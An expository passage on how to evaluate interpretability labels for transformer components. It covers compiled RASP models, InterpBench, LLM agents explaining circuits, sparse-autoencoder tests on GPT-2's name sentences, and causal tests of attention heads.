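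The compiler builds a graph of the program's operations and lists the values each one can take. It translates each operation into an MLP block or attention head, then arranges these in layers. Each variable gets directions in the residual stream that no other variable may use.

One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP layer writes 1 for each "x" and 0 for every other token. An attention head in the next layer spreads its attention evenly over the tokens so far and averages those numbers. The correct label for the MLP layer is "is the letter x", a surface feature, and the correct label for the head is "attends evenly to everything so far", a routing concept, so the model covers both kinds of vocabulary. The architecture requires attention and MLP layers to alternate, so the model also has one of each that does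 nothing. These idle layers make good controls.

Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations and no overlapping features, so a labelling method could do well on them and fail on ordinary networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore train new networks to carry out the same programs. Their collection has 86 small models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the name-sentence circuit.

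The training method assigns each step of a program to a component of the network. It then runs both on one input, and replaces the result of a step and the activation of its assigned component with their values from a second input. The network learns to give the same output as the program after this swap. An earlier version did only this, so components outside the circuit could still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues also swap the activations of those components and penalise the network if its output changes.

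The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary trained models. But when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The models are also very small, and each implements only one algorithm, so none of their heads has several unrelated roles.

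A more certain answer key can reveal differences that a less certain one hides. Earlier comparisons of ACDC and subnetwork probing, two methods for finding a circuit's components, relied partly on circuits found by hand and showed no clear difference. On 16 of these models, ACDC was clearly better.

Most benchmarks grade whether a method finds the right components, but not how well it describes them. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, add descriptions to 84 of the InterpBench models. They give each of 163 components a short note on its role and one of five tags, such as "indicator" for the part that detects the letter x. They left out the name-sentence task because a language model might remember the published roles.

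Their labelling system examines a component, proposes a role, and tests it by intervening on the component. It sees the list of tags only after it has settled on a role, so the list can't shape the hypothesis. They tried it with four language models:

| Model | Correct tags | Quality of the descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct account of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
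| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

A recovery test is easy to pass when the vocabulary has only a few broad terms, so the tags need a baseline, as GPT-2's heads did. "Mapper" applies to 72 of the 163 components, so always answering "mapper" would score 44%. The counts also suggest that three of the tags apply only to MLP layers and the other two only to attention heads, because the tag totals exactly match the numbers of those components (120 and 43). If so, calling every MLP layer a "mapper" and every head an "aggregator" would score 64% without looking inside the model. Qwen's 67% is only slightly higher, which fits its poor descriptions.

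For a more realistic case, Khan and colleagues also tested Claude and GPT-5.4 on a published circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. Claude explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly. GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. The answer key is again another team's interpretation, which Claude and GPT-5.4 may remember.

### Grading learned features on the name sentences

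The InterpBench models are too small to test learned features properly, since they have few features and little need to store them as overlapping directions. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) returns to GPT-2 small and the name sentences, but takes the known answers from the sentences instead of the heads. Three facts describe each sentence: the indirect object's name (IO), the repeated subject's name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). These facts are certain, but the model may not represent them in that form.

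To check that it does, they build a reference dictionary. The vector for "IO is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. A component's activation $a$ should then be close to the overall average $\bar a$ plus three such vectors:

$$a \approx \bar a + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

Makelov and colleagues changed the name Mary to Anna in an activation by subtracting one vector and adding another. More than 80% of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when they inserted the real activation from a sentence about Anna. They call the choice of attributes crucial, and other sets of attributes they tried worked no better.

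This dictionary provides a standard for judging learned features. Three tests measure whether the features preserve the model's performance on the task, whether changing a few of them changes one attribute, and whether they fit descriptions in terms of the attributes. The first two don't depend on what the features mean, so a dictionary can pass them even if it divides up the sentences differently. The third also allows combinations, such as "Mary, in first place" or a group of up to 10 names.

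Editing the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the name sentences could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but it took more edits than with the reference dictionary. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more edits for a noticeable effect. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the name sentences but kept their feature directions random. These did about as well as the ones trained on web text.

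Yet many of the web-text features could be described in terms of names and positions, and the descriptions agreed with the documented roles of the heads. This vocabulary would have passed a test that checked only its labels. Makelov and colleagues did not tune the autoencoders thoroughly, so better-tuned ones might beat the control.

The reference dictionary can also show what a learned vocabulary lacks. The queries of head 10.0, a name mover, contain both names, and removing either affects the answer about equally. But the autoencoders found many features for the indirect object and few for the subject, apparently because the subject's vectors are slightly shorter. When the researchers weakened the indirect object's vectors, more features for the subject appeared. Without the reference dictionary, someone reading the learned features would have concluded that the head barely uses the subject's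 name.

### When the known components are the easy ones

The main objection to all these tests is that reference sets are not representative. Researchers document the components they manage to explain, usually those with a large effect on a simple task. The reference set for GPT-2 small covers a minority of its heads and records one role for each, although most heads probably have several. Researchers also tend to take their concepts from the same papers as their reference heads. A recovery rate of 81% on these heads therefore can't be used to estimate how many other heads the vocabulary would describe correctly.

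Compiled models come with known answers, but they can still favour one vocabulary over another. RASP has an operation for selecting positions, and the compiler turns each use of it into an attention head, so every working head in a compiled model follows a clear routing rule. Routing concepts are therefore very likely to fit these heads, while part-of-speech labels are very unlikely to, because the inputs are strings of letters and numbers with no grammar. These models are suitable for checking that a measurement works, but not for comparing the two vocabularies fairly.

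A vocabulary that can't describe a head with one clear role is unlikely to do better on a head with four vague ones. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument about methods for finding circuits. They argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model that implements one algorithm won't be reliable on a large language model. The fifth step matters because a label that fails the test may still be right elsewhere. For example, the label that head 7.9 got from learned features counts as a miss on the name sentences but may be right for ordinary text.

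Holding out a known role before choosing the concepts reduces the circularity of testing a vocabulary on roles it was written to describe. For example, one person could remove every paper on induction heads from the reading list and ask a colleague to write a vocabulary from the rest. The number of induction heads that vocabulary then identifies would roughly indicate how well it would describe undiscovered roles. The four routing concepts would probably do badly on this test without "induction target".

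Researchers can run a causal test on any head, even one whose function isn't already known, because a label implies a prediction they can check. If a head tracks the subject of a verb and the model relies on it, redirecting its attention to another noun should make the model treat that noun as the subject. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* reports this experiment on four subject-verb heads in GPT-2. With all four redirected, the model still preferred continuations that fit the true subject, but less strongly. The evidence that these heads matter more than random ones was limited and conflicting. A recovery test based on attention would have counted all four labels as correct. The labels do describe the heads' attention accurately, but they give little information about what the model's predictions depend on.

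A weak effect can also mean that other heads compensate, as the backup name movers do, so it is safer to intervene on groups of heads as well as single heads. The heads to test should be drawn at random from the whole model, because otherwise the result would not apply to heads nobody has studied. If the predictions held for 24 of 30 heads, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate across the whole model would be about 61% to 92%.
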